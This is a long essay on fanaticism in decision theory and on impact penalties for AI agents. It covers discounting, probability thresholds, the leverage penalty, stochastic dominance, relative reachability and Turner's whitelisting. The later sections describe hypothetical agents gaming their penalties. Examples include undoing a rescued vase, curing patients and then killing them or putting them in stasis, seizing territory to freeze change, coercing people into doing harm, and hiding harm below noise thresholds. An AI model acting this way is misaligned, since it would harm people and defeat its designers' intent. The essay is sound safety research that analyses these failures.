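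For effects that an agent causes, a time discount already achieves much of what a distance discount would, because distant effects also come late. A distance discount alone would still give full weight to a billion years of life on Earth.

Distance seems no better than date as a reason to care less about someone's suffering, and discounting by distance also sets people with the same principles against each other. Suppose two agents live on different planets, and each gives lives on the other's planet 40 per cent weight. Each can save either one person at home or two on the other planet. Each counts the two as 0.8 of a life, so both save the one at home, and each values the combined result at 1.4 lives. If both had saved the two on the other planet, each would have valued the result at 2.8.

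A sharper cut-off would count only what lies in the agent's causal future, the region its actions could still affect. This would not change the choices of an agent that adds up value without a cap, but it would remove ancient Egypt and the unreachable aliens from a capped agent's total, which seems to be exactly the fix the capped view needs.

Tarsney and Thomas object that the agent would no longer be trying to make the world better, only its own part of it. They also show that agents with this restriction can work against each other even when they share a theory and have perfect information. In their example, two people each maximise average well-being in their own causal future:

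- The first creates either a person at level 0, who will be dead before the second chooses, or a person at level −1, who will live alongside whoever the second creates.
- The second then creates either three people at level 5 or one person at level 6.

If the first creates the neutral life, the second would choose the one person at level 6, which gives an average of 3 by the first's reckoning. If the miserable person is alive, the second does better by choosing the three people, which gives an average of 3.5. The first therefore creates the miserable life, though both would have preferred the neutral life followed by the three people.

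The cut-off may not remove enough of the background either. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹² wild mammals and 10¹⁴ wild vertebrates will live over the next century, and most choices hardly change how many of them will live at each level of well-being. These animals are all within our causal future, so a capped agent would still have to know how their lives will go before it could rank options that don't affect them.

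## Decision rules that give small probabilities less weight

Someone who gives every life full weight, regardless of place or time, can still try to avoid the fanatical conclusion by changing how probabilities enter the calculation. The simplest change is to treat very unlikely outcomes as impossible. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 for the St Petersburg gamble, and Bradley Monton named the rule after him in 2019. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes, with high probability, end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". He would round very small probabilities down to zero, whatever the utilities. Nicholas Smith defends a similar rule.

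Suppose the threshold is 10⁻¹⁵. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10³⁸ lives then counts for nothing, and the agent saves the ten people in front of her. Bostrom's 2003 argument is unaffected, because the percentage point of risk it considers is far above the threshold. But a 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance of 10³⁸ lives is also above the threshold. It is worth 2 × 10²³ expected lives, so it still outweighs everyone on Earth.

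The rule also gives different results depending on how people divide a project. In Tarsney's model, a million dollars increases humanity's chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is above the threshold. If 100,000 people gave ten dollars each, each donor would increase it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ and would have to regard the gift as worthless.

### Dividing one outcome into many

Any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Suppose a treatment is certain to save a patient, and someone in the next room tosses a coin fifty times. Each exact sequence of tosses has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. If we count the patient's survival combined with each sequence as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold and the rule ignores the patient's survival.

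We could avoid this by merging equally good outcomes, but not if each sequence leads to a slightly different number of survivors, because then no two outcomes are equally good. Tail Discounting works better. It orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small amount of probability at each end, so the middle still counts however finely we divide the outcomes.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the threshold rule, including this one, either still gives fanatical verdicts or leads to circular preferences. Tail Discounting could give a fanatical verdict in the following case. Suppose there is a 10⁻¹⁵ chance, whatever the agent does, that the universe will turn out to contain 10⁵⁰ happy lives. That possibility takes up all the probability that the rule ignores at the top. The 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10³⁸ lives then counts in full, so the agent abandons the ten people.

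To prevent this, she might compare options two at a time and ignore any difference that is unlikely to arise. For example, an agent who ignores chances below one in 500 might face a wheel with a thousand equally likely numbers. For each number, someone offers her a deal that pays her $1 unless the wheel stops there, in which case she pays $10,000. She ignores the chance of losing each deal, so she always prefers having one more. But if she accepts all thousand, she will win $999 and lose $10,000 whatever happens, so she prefers having none to having them all. Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't solve the problem either.

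The philosopher Petra Kosonen has examined several ways to formulate these rules, and argues that they leave people open to exploitation. The rules violate Independence, the principle that mixing the same extra possibility into two gambles should not change which is better. Take the same agent, with a threshold of one in 500, and suppose she has a ticket that gives her a 1 in 300 chance of $10,000 if a coin lands heads:

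1. Her overall chance of the prize is 1 in 600, so she considers the ticket worthless. She pays ten cents to exchange it for one that pays $1 on heads.
2. The coin lands heads. A 1 in 300 chance of $10,000 is now above her threshold and worth $33 to her, so she pays another ten cents to swap the dollar for it.

She now has what her first ticket would have given her, but is twenty cents poorer. If the coin lands tails, she has lost ten cents and gained nothing. An agent that foresaw the second trade could refuse the first. Kosonen considers ways to avoid exploitation but still concludes that the possibility of exploitation makes discounting less plausible.

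Thresholds may have an advantage in population ethics. Many people would choose a guaranteed mediocre life over a sufficiently small chance of a great one. Jacob Nebel showed that, with some plausible further assumptions, this preference leads to the repugnant conclusion. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, reports Kosonen's argument that someone who rounds small probabilities down to zero can keep the preference and reject the conclusion, but finds that this combination has its own problems. Barrington also points out that excluding a possibility distorts every choice it bears on. The agent will never bet that the excluded event will happen, and she would accept a penny for promising to hand over everything she owns if it did.

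### The leverage penalty

The leverage penalty makes extreme claims less probable from the start, so an agent doesn't need to ignore them. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that, before looking at the evidence, an agent should give a probability of only about 1/N to being able to decide the fate of N people, since only about one person in N could be in that position. Yudkowsky named the penalty and developed the idea in a 2013 post, *Pascal's Muggle*.

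Suppose a stranger offers to save N lives for five dollars. Apart from the penalty, the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that such offers are ever genuine. The expected number of lives saved is:

10⁻⁶ × (1/N) × N = 10⁻⁶

The stranger gains nothing by naming a larger N. A good health charity saves a life for several thousand dollars, so giving it five dollars saves about a thousandth of a life and is the better choice.

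The 1/N penalty causes problems once the stranger offers evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, he opens a gap in the sky. Suppose this is 10¹² times as likely if his powers are real as if they are not, and that N is 10¹⁰⁰. The agent's probability that his offer is real rises from 10⁻¹⁰⁶ to 10⁻⁹⁴, so she remains almost certain that he is lying. For a large enough N, even a lifetime of miracles would not convince her that a genuine offer was real. Yet she still pays him, because a 10⁻⁹⁴ chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives is worth a million expected lives. A steeper penalty, such as 1/N², would prevent that, but she would need even more evidence to believe a true claim, and Hanson's reasoning supports only 1/N.

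Bostrom's argument also gives a small group enormous leverage. On his cautious figures, the supercluster could support 10³⁰ lives over a billion years, and the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now may determine whether those lives exist. If each of us could equally well have been any of the 10³⁰, the chance of being among the 10¹⁰ would be 10⁻²⁰. Bostrom would value a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival at 10²⁸ lives, but multiplying by 10⁻²⁰ as a penalty for leverage would reduce that to 10⁸. This is close to the number of people now alive whom the same increase would save in expectation, so counting future generations would only about double the case for preventing extinction. The penalty would not help the case for speed, because it would reduce the value of earlier settlement by the same factor.

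But we have overwhelming evidence that we live before anyone from Earth has settled the stars, so the penalty must count against the claim that the future will be large. This is also the conclusion of the doomsday argument, which is based on our place in the order of human births. Suppose that humanity had already settled a thousand stars, and that this and other evidence favoured eventual success by 10¹² to one. An agent who started with even odds and then applied a penalty of 10⁻²⁰ would still put the odds at a hundred million to one against settling the supercluster. A defender can reply that a claim to hold an extraordinary position requires extraordinary evidence. But such long odds are hard to believe when the project is already under way. Even at those odds, the expected number of lives would be one hundred-millionth of 10²⁸, or 10²⁰, so the project would still be important.

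### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* leaves the values and probabilities unchanged but drops the requirement to maximise expected value. It relies instead on stochastic dominance, the principle used in Wilkinson's Egypt argument. This principle favours one option over another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

Tarsney illustrates this with a fair coin and two tickets. The first pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails, and the second pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. The second ticket pays less on heads, but it still dominates the first, because both give a 1/2 chance of at least $1 and only the second gives any chance of $2. Almost all decision theorists agree that choosing a dominated option is irrational. Tarsney makes the bolder proposal that any option is rationally permissible unless another dominates it.

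The proposal looks far too weak when only the lives at stake are uncertain. A 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people doesn't dominate a 51 per cent chance of saving ten, because the second gives a slightly better chance of saving at least one person. Tarsney's main finding is that uncertainty about everything else can make up for this weakness.

Tarsney imagines that Methuselah is the only conscious being who will ever exist and has just one choice to make. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 years. Neither option dominates, and Tarsney thinks either would be reasonable. In a second version, a box also gives Methuselah a random number of extra years, happy or unhappy, whichever option he chooses. The number comes from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000, so half the time it lies between −10,000 and 10,000. The table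 shows his chances of reaching various totals, with unhappy years counted as negative.

| Total years of at least | With the certain 100 years | With the 10% chance of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| −5,000 | 65.01% | 65.12% |
| 100 | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| 1,000 | 47.14% | 47.30% |
| 10,000 | 25.16% | 25.26% |

The gamble also gives a better chance of reaching every other total, so it now dominates the safe option. The safe option moves the whole distribution of totals up by 100 years, while the gamble moves a tenth of it up by 1,500, an average of 150. Because the distribution is nearly flat over such short distances, the chance of passing any given total rises roughly in proportion to the average shift. Methuselah can no longer defend the safe option as a guarantee of 100 years, because he is now more likely to get at least that many by gambling.

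An altruist who cares about the total value of the world is in much the same position as Methuselah. That total is the value she adds plus the value of everything else, which she knows very little about. Beings in galaxies she can't affect could therefore determine whether she should take a risk to save lives. This may seem odd, but Tarsney answers that they affect her choice in the same way as the box affects Methuselah's.

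### The conditions

The result assumes that total value is the sum of the value of the agent's act and the value of everything else, and that the value of everything else is statistically independent of what she chooses and how it turns out. Her uncertainty about the value of everything else must also be wide compared with the stakes, and its probability distribution must have heavy enough tails that moving a fixed distance along the curve never changes its height by more than some fixed factor.

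Tarsney proves that one option dominates another whenever:

expected upside ÷ expected downside > greatest change in the curve's height over the range of possible results

Suppose an act has an even chance of saving two people or killing one, and the alternative is to do nothing. The upside is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the downside is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the ratio is 2. The two results differ by three lives. The act therefore dominates doing nothing if the height of the agent's probability curve for the value of the rest of the world never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives. A Laplace distribution, whose tails are only just heavy enough, meets this condition if its central 95 per cent range extends at least about 13 lives either way, and everyone's actual uncertainty is much wider than that.

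The bell curve fails the tail condition because it falls ever more steeply. With a standard deviation of 500 lives, this act would raise the chance of reaching each total down to about 240 standard deviations below the mean, but would very slightly lower it for totals below that, which is enough to rule out dominance. Tarsney replies that if we give any credence to a distribution with heavier tails, the resulting mixture will have heavy tails too. This is a good reply unless we also round tiny probabilities down to zero.

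### Which long shots remain optional

For ordinary risks, dominance requires nearly the same choices as expected value. Tarsney considers an agent who is 95 per cent confident that the rest of the world's value lies within 500 lives of zero. The agent can take an act with a 50 per cent chance of killing one person and a probability p of saving two. Expected value favours the act when p is above 0.25, and dominance requires it when p is above about 0.2523.

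If the act might instead save 2,000 people, expected value favours it when p is above 0.00025, but dominance requires it only when p is above about 0.0030, which is twelve times as high. Increasing the number of people it might save would hardly lower the second threshold, because the act increases the risk of ending up just below some totals, and the chance of success can reduce that risk by at most p.

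Tarsney derives a rule of thumb for choosing between saving s lives for certain and a small chance of an astronomical number. Dominance can require the long shot only if its probability is above roughly:

s ÷ spread

where the spread is the width of the range that contains the middle half of the agent's distribution for the value of everything else. With ten lives at stake and a spread of a billion, the threshold is about 10⁻⁸. Below that, she may save the ten however large the prize. She may also refuse Pascal's mugger, and for this her credence in his promises doesn't have to fall as fast as the promises grow, as the leverage penalty requires. It only has to fall below the threshold.

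This threshold applies to the total probability of a set of results, so it avoids the problem of finely divided outcomes. It isn't arbitrary, because it follows from the stakes and the agent's uncertainty. But it may be very low. If we cannot tell whether the average life of the 5 × 10²⁰ past vertebrates in Tarsney and Thomas's estimate was worth plus or minus a thousandth of a good human life, those animals alone give a spread of about 10¹⁸ good human lives. An agent with that spread is permitted to save ten people instead of taking a 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving 10³⁸ lives. But if the chance is one in a trillion, she must take it and let the ten die, even though many people would call that a mugging too.

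The 10⁻³⁰ chance would become compulsory only if the spread were around 10³¹ lives. This is possible. Tarsney points out that nobody has found an upper limit on the size of the universe. He uses a prior from cosmology on which, if the universe is finite, the probability that it is at least a given size falls only a hundredfold when that size increases a thousandfold. But the agent would have to consider it a serious possibility that value on the order of 10³¹ lives, good or bad, exists beyond her influence. A faint suspicion that the universe is vast and full of life is not enough, because it makes the tails of the distribution heavier without widening the middle half, on which the threshold depends.

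Tarsney accepts that his rule may require gambles that seem fanatical. He argues that dominance is much more secure than our intuitions about tiny probabilities, so if a strange gamble turns out to be dominant, we have learned something important about it. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* treats his result as an argument for speculative projects over supposedly safe ones. Tarsney suggests that longtermists use the result this way when the probabilities are not too small. If the same money could either save 100 people or reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a billion, a spread well above 10¹¹ lives would probably make the second option required.

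An agent whose capped value function is strictly increasing must also choose dominant options, because a cap changes how much better one total is than another but not which is better. The agent with the hyperbolic tangent function could save the ten people because we assumed she knew exactly how many other lives there were.

### Doubts about dominance as a complete rule

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, praises dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail but calls using it as a complete replacement absurd. Sempere reads the proposal as leaving the rationality of a decision undefined whenever neither option dominates. Tarsney instead says that both options are then permissible, which is less strange but still gives the agent no guidance. His rule allows her either to refuse the mugger or to pay him. Someone designing an agent, or deciding where to donate, would need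 a further principle for the same cases that prompted the search for a new rule.

A weaker conclusion avoids this problem. Anyone who rejects dominated options, whatever else they believe about risk, must follow expected value closely in most ordinary choices if they care about total value and are uncertain enough about the part of it their choice doesn't affect. In the 2020 revision of his paper, Tarsney argues that this extends to people who also give weight to promises and other duties, and at least partly to those who care only about their family, village or nation.

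A distribution with heavy enough tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, has no defined expected value. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution of this kind for the value of humanity's future. Expected value theory would then imply that no real option is ever better than another. Dominance can still rank some options that expected value cannot. For example, a St Petersburg ticket with one extra unit added to every prize dominates the ordinary ticket, although both have infinite expected value.

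If the universe contains infinite amounts of good and bad, it isn't clear that there is a total for an agent to increase. Tarsney suggests that when an agent's options don't change the probabilities of the infinite possibilities, she can compare the options as though the world were finite. This requires her to have some credence that the world is finite, and he acknowledges that a full answer must wait for a satisfactory theory of how to rank infinite worlds.

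## Side-effect penalties and whitelisting

Philosophers devised capped values and rules about small probabilities for people who care about the whole universe. An engineer may only want a robot to carry a box across a room without breaking the vase in its way, but the penalty she adds to protect the vase may depend mostly on what happens to distant stars.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for how far the world has moved from a baseline. A flat ban on irreversible changes would be too strict, because a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose instead that the robot loses 5 points for breaking anything, loses 1 point for the time it takes to walk round a vase in its way, and earns 50 points for the omelette. It then walks round the vase and breaks the eggs.

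On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna described this research as "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated, but a general rule such as "have a low impact" may be easier to capture. It might also cover the worst cases, since an AI that turned the Earth into paperclips would do so as a side effect of making them. *Low impact*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, expresses the same hope but adds that nobody yet knows how to state the rule precisely.

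One reader of Turner's whitelisting post doubted that such a rule would matter in the long run. The reader argued that an AI cannot make money or win a war without many side effects, so it would need a detailed model of which ones people mind. With that model, it wouldn't need a separate penalty. Turner replied that designers may not know whether an AI has learned the right values, so they may want a second safeguard, much as they might want an off switch.

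### How distant changes swamp the vase

Suppose a broken vase adds 1 unit to the penalty. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, and suppose that anything the robot does changes each of them by 10⁻²⁰ of a unit. Together they add:

10²² × 10⁻²⁰ = 100 units

If every plan added exactly 100 units, the stars would not affect which plan has the lowest penalty. But suppose walking round the vase takes slightly longer and disturbs the stars 2 per cent more. The careful plan then has a penalty of 102 and the careless plan 101, so the robot breaks the vase.

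Changing λ, the weight on the penalty, doesn't help. If the robot can avoid the whole penalty by doing nothing, and moving the box earns 10 points, it will move the box only if 100λ is less than 10, so λ must be below 0.1. The penalty for breaking the vase is then less than a tenth of a point, and the robot will break the vase rather than take a detour that loses more points than that.

If every action gets the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer favors actions that leave the vase intact. This could happen with the penalty Yudkowsky considered, which counts affected particles. Arbital warns that designers might not notice the problem during training. An early version of an AI might model only a few objects and some obvious links between them, so its penalty would appear to work. The same AI might become dangerous once it learned enough physics to see that everything it does affects everything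 else.

Unlikely events can also outweigh the vase in an agent's decisions. Arbital describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with this penalty would have spent all its effort on making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even smaller. To avoid this fanaticism about harm, a penalty must not grow faster than the probability of incurring it falls.

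### Choosing a baseline

A penalty for change also needs a baseline. The simplest is the state of the world when the designer switched the agent on. Every later change then counts against the agent, whatever caused it. Suppose each of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's affectable universe has one supernova a century, and each supernova or broken vase counts as one unit. The penalty then grows by 200 million units a year while the agent does nothing. An agent able to prevent one supernova in a million would reduce the penalty by 200 units a year, and would be willing to break as many as 200 vases a year to do so.

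Krakovna and colleagues tested a small version of this problem. They trained a program by trial and error in a grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The program earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. When the researchers used either of two kinds of penalty for changes from the starting state, the program removed the sushi, because the customer eating it would have counted as a change. When they measured the same penalties against a world in which the program did nothing, it left the sushi alone.

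This inaction baseline penalizes the agent only for what it changes, so the agent isn't penalized for supernovae that would have happened anyway. However, it can make the agent undo its own good work. In another test, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for rescuing it. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. With several penalties of this kind, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points and then put the vase back to break. Similarly, an AI that cured cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure.

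To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change then counts once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing it later.

| Baseline | What it compares the world with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that others cause |
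| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the good it has done |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent may escape blame for delayed effects |

Delayed effects are a problem because a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the comparison treats the breakage as bound to happen anyway. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both worlds forward and compare their futures. They also point out that doing nothing can be harmful. A self-driving car that did nothing on a winding road would crash, so the penalty would ignore coffee that the car spilled on the seats.

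*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes inaction as a common baseline in this research. But this baseline excludes from the penalty only the distant events that the agent doesn't influence. If the agent's sneeze moves atoms in other galaxies, that movement still counts as a difference from the baseline. Arbital suggests that an AI penalized for its effects might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state it would have been in if the AI had done nothing.

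Two AIs could also each have a large effect without counting it. If each would do the other's work when the other did nothing, each can reason that its own inaction would make almost no difference. According to Arbital, Stuart Armstrong was the first to notice this problem.

### How whitelisting works

Turner introduced whitelisting in the post he wrote as TurnTrout in June 2018. Instead of measuring how far particles move, it considers what kinds of objects are present and which changes from one kind to another the designer has allowed:

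1. The agent divides what it perceives into objects, such as chairs, phones and vases.
2. For each object it keeps a set of probabilities for what the object is. It might be 90 per cent sure that something is a vase and 10 per cent sure that it is a heap of shards.
3. The designer shows it examples of acceptable changes, perhaps on video. These make up the whitelist.
4. After the agent acts, it updates its probabilities and adds up how much probability has moved from one kind of object to another. Movements on the list are free, and the rest count towards the penalty.

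If the agent drops the vase and becomes 90 per cent sure that it is now shards, a probability of 0.8 has moved from "vase" to "shards". Unless that change is on the whitelist, the agent incurs a penalty for the 0.8 shift.

A designer can allow shards to become a vase but not the reverse, so the agent can repair things but not break them. A measure of distance between particles scores both changes the same. The agent can also chain permissions. If wood may become planks and planks may become a table, it can turn wood into a table. One reader pointed out that going through the intermediate stage might be much harder than making the table directly, and Turner agreed that this could take extra time or resources.

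Separate categories are crude. Permission to paint a red tile blue says nothing about painting it yellow, and it would be tedious to list every pair of colours. Turner therefore also suggested representing objects as points in a space that the agent learns from examples, where similar objects lie close together. If an object moves from z₁ to z₂, he offers this as one possible measure of how far the change is from anything on the list:

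dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = the smallest value of d(z₁, start) + d(z₂, end) over all changes on the list

Here d is straight-line distance, and "start" and "end" are the points an object moved from and to in a permitted example. Suppose the only permitted change goes from (1, 1) to (5, 1), and the agent moves an object from (1, 0) to (5, 1). The starting points are 1 apart and the end points are the same, so the dissimilarity is 1. If the permitted change went from (5, 1) to (1, 1) instead, the dissimilarity would be about 8.1.

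This lets the agent generalise, but it could generalise too far. A reader asked how a system that extends permission from one colour of tile to another would avoid treating permission to turn a red traffic light green as permission to turn a green one red. Turner accepted that he couldn't expect sensible generalisation in such cases, and said the agent might have to incur a small penalty for painting tiles.

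Taken literally, the formula also handles tiny changes badly. If an object hardly moves, z₁ and z₂ are almost the same point, and that point can't be close to both ends of a long permitted change, so the penalty doesn't shrink towards zero as the change does. To stop the stars from dominating the total, the designer would have to add examples of objects that stay almost exactly as they were.

### The grid-world test

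Turner tried the simpler version, with separate categories, in 100 randomly generated grid worlds no larger than five squares by five. An agent earned points for reaching a goal square quickly and lost none for breaking things on the way. He compared an ordinary Q-learner, a program that learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation, with one that also had a whitelist.

To imitate imperfect vision, he made the agents' confidence in each object's true category vary around 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of between zero and 17.5 percentage points. With what he considered reasonable noise, the whitelisting agent completed every level without breaking anything, while the ordinary agent broke over 80 vases. As the noise increased, the whitelisting agent failed to complete some levels, up to about ten out of 100, while the ordinary agent still completed them all.

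These results show that the method can discourage an agent from breaking objects that its designer never mentioned in the reward. Its failures were also the safer kind, because the agent broke almost nothing even in heavy noise. But the grids contained no people who might change things themselves and nothing beyond the room, so the test gives no evidence about how a whitelist would handle distant events.

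Turner noticed other gaps. A whitelist of objects would not stop an agent from erasing a hard drive with a powerful magnet, because the drive would still be a drive. An agent might also start something harmful, look away while it happened, and treat the wreckage as a new object. Both gaps would be serious for events in space, where the agent would rarely observe the results.

### Permitting distant changes

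Sorting things by kind already removes much of the distant noise. A star that moves by the width of an atom is still a star, so the movement adds nothing to the penalty. But if an action makes each of 10²² stars 10⁻²⁰ less likely to remain a star, the penalty is again 100 units. Turner's answer was to add distant changes to the whitelist, because we have little interest in controlling exactly how supernovae happen. The whitelist can exempt everything in a distant region or only very small shifts. The table shows the penalty in each case.

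| What the agent does | No exemption | Whole region exempt | Only tiny shifts exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks one vase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes every distant star 10⁻²⁰ less likely to remain a star | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroys one distant star | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destroys all 10²² distant stars | 10²² | 0 | 10²² |

Exempting the whole distant region makes the vase count again, but it also lets the agent destroy the stars there without penalty. Turner granted that blowing up distant stars would be a waste, and a designer who shared Bostrom's values would have exempted almost everything she cared about.

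The agent would also need a reason to harm the stars and a way to reach them. The need to reach them provides some protection, because building rockets changes nearby objects and would still incur a penalty. But that penalty might be small. An agent with any use for a galaxy's resources might accept the penalty for launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes, because nothing its self-copying machine did on arrival would incur a penalty.

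Even without an exemption, the penalty for destroying a star is no larger than the penalty for breaking a vase, because each object has only one unit of probability to move between categories, however large or valuable it is. With so many stars, the total penalty can be too high even though the penalty for each star is too low. To correct this, the designer would need to weight objects differently, which requires the value judgements that a general penalty was supposed to avoid.

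Exempting only tiny shifts looks better in the table. Turner's version already does something similar by reducing the penalty for a shift in belief that is probably just noise in the data. He points out that an agent could exploit this by causing harm so slowly that each step looked like noise. It could destroy a star in the same way. Rules that ignore small probabilities have a similar weakness, because they can ignore a large outcome if it is divided into small enough pieces.

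The whitelist can also be combined with an inaction baseline. Turner suggested a quota for each kind of change, equal to the number that would have happened if the agent had done nothing. With a quota for supernovae, natural ones would incur no penalty, but extra ones would. An agent that prevented one supernova could still cause another elsewhere without exceeding the quota, but a quota is much less permissive than exempting all supernovae.

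Turner also hoped that logical uncertainty would leave most reasonable plans with roughly the same amount of distant noise.

### Who decides what counts as distant

The entries on Turner's list describe kinds of objects regardless of location, so permission for a star to become a supernova remnant would also cover the Sun. The agent would still be penalized for killing everyone on Earth, since that change isn't on the list, but not for destroying the Sun. To protect the Sun, the designer has to define "distant star" as a separate category and decide where the distant region begins.

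Her answer depends on the purpose of the penalty. *low impact versus low side effects*, a post written after a conversation with Krakovna, describes a case where Venus warms by one degree while an AI is looking for a cure for cancer. If the penalty is meant to measure harm to people, the warming hardly matters, and most of us would gladly accept it in exchange for the cure. But the warming is a disaster if the penalty is meant to keep the AI's influence small, because only an immensely powerful AI could heat another planet, and the change would show that its designers had lost control of it.

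This is a good argument against exempting whole regions. A designer worried that an AI might become too powerful should give extra weight to large distant changes, because they are the clearest sign of power. She can still ignore the tiny disturbances that any action causes. But she then has to set a size threshold for the changes that count, and the agent may find ways to stay below it.

An exemption also weakens the main advantage of whitelisting. Turner observed that if a designer leaves a harmless change off the list, the agent misses an opportunity but does nothing unsafe. Arbital likewise recommends whitelists over blacklists, because a list of forbidden actions won't cover powers that the AI acquires later. But a whitelist that permits every change beyond a certain distance also permits whatever the AI later becomes able to do there. If people eventually settled that region, the list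 would not protect them unless somebody had changed it.

The effects that a whitelist rules out may also change when the agent's concepts change. Turner imagines a list that forbids breaking a floor into tiles. The agent later comes to see the floor as a collection of tiles, so it can remove them without changing one kind of thing into another. Researchers call this kind of problem an ontological crisis.

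Exemptions for distant objects could fail in the same way. Suppose an agent learned "sun" and "star" as separate categories, and its designer permitted it to destroy stars. If it then discovered that the Sun is a star, the permission would extend to the Sun. Turner suggests that a change of concepts should not change the score of any possible world. This is a sensible test of the change, but not a method for translating the agent's old list. He thought it would be hard to prove that such a change had left a list intact.

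### Clinginess

Turner calls an agent clingy if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them. The agent in Krakovna and colleagues' test was being clingy when it removed the sushi. A whitelisting agent is clingy because it is penalised for any unlisted change in its beliefs about objects, even if somebody else causes the change. To keep the penalty low, it may put vases, and perhaps people, into protective storage before doing its task.

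The AI safety researcher Abram Demski considered this the most damaging fault in the proposal. He argued that a good safeguard should do no harm when added to an AI that already has the right goals, but whitelisting would make such an AI try to reduce the impact of everything in the universe. It might want to take over all the space it could reach and install devices to prevent change. Exempting distant events would weaken that incentive, but it would not stop the agent from interfering with people nearby.

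Demski also thought the penalty would work badly over both short and long periods. If it covered only immediate effects, the agent would not care if every vase fell over after the agent had finished. If it covered later effects too, the agent might cure a patient and then kill him, because a patient who survived would go on to make many changes that weren't on the whitelist. Turner agreed that a clingy agent would probably cure people's cancer and then put them in stasis. He expected this problem to disappear if someone could remove the clinginess.

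Demski and Turner disagreed about what the penalty would compare. Demski worried that an agent that already knew what it was going to do could do anything without penalty, because the results would not change its beliefs. Turner replied that the penalty compares the agent's beliefs about the state of the world at successive moments, rather than comparing its expectations with what happened. On that reading, breaking a vase still counts as a change even if the agent fully expected it. Demski also pointed out that penalising changes of belief gives the agent a reason to learn as little as possible. Turner had noticed this too, but regarded it as part of the wider problem of making agents want to know the truth.

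Demski also objected to Turner's claim that whitelisting contributes to safety in the short and medium term. He feared that methods suited to cleaning robots would give people false confidence about much more capable systems. Turner answered that he had been open about where the method would fail, and that someone who worked through its failures with him might see how much harder the problem was. Demski later apologised for discouraging a newcomer, though he still thought researchers should present such work as exploration.

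Another reader suggested penalizing the agent only for unlisted changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing. Turner thought this would help but not be enough, because people react to what an agent does. If a robot moves a vase to a different table and the owner then decides to smash it, the breakage would not have happened without the robot, so the robot would still have a reason to restrain the owner.

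Two weeks after the original post, Turner outlined a more elaborate rule. At every step, the agent compares what would happen if it acted with what would happen if it stopped, taking into account how people would respond to what it has done so far. The rule penalizes the agent only for effects that appear when it acts and that actually occur. It would penalize the robot for moving the vase, if that were not allowed, but not for the owner's decision to smash it.

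This removes the agent's incentive to restrain people, but because it isn't penalized for human decisions, it now has a reason to threaten or persuade somebody to do the damage for it. Turner saw no simple way to distinguish forcing a man to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which he happens to break one. He also assumed that the agent could predict everyone's behaviour perfectly. A reader pointed out that with a less capable agent, harm could pass unnoticed through long chains of small effects that nobody can model. Most influence on distant places would take that form.

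### Asking people about side effects

An agent that is unsure whether a change is acceptable could ask its user. Singh (2017) presented this approach in a workshop talk, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, the year before Turner's post. The published version, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), illustrates it with a robot that must switch something off in a building containing doors, boxes and a carpet. The robot may change only what its user has explicitly permitted. If it could do better by moving a box or crossing the carpet, it can ask whether the user would mind.

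The user's time is limited, so the robot looks for the question that minimises its maximum regret, meaning the most reward it could miss by not having asked a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, later considered a robot that has no plan it knows to be safe. This robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

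The querying robot always obeys its list, whereas a whitelisting agent will accept a penalty if the reward is high enough. But someone must first describe the robot's world as a set of separate features, such as whether a particular door is open. Turner doubted that anyone could do this for the real world, and asked how the robot would classify a door that was slightly ajar. Krakovna and colleagues also think that the approach, in its present form, is not a general solution because it depends on these features.

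Querying could help with distant effects if the agent used its impact measure to decide what to ask about. Arbital suggests listing a plan's effects in order of size, so that the agent's operators can check all the large ones. The agent would not have to add up the small effects. If a plan destroyed a star and broke some vases, the star would be near the top of the list, followed by the vases. The 10²² minute disturbances would come last, so their number would not keep the operators from seeing the vases.

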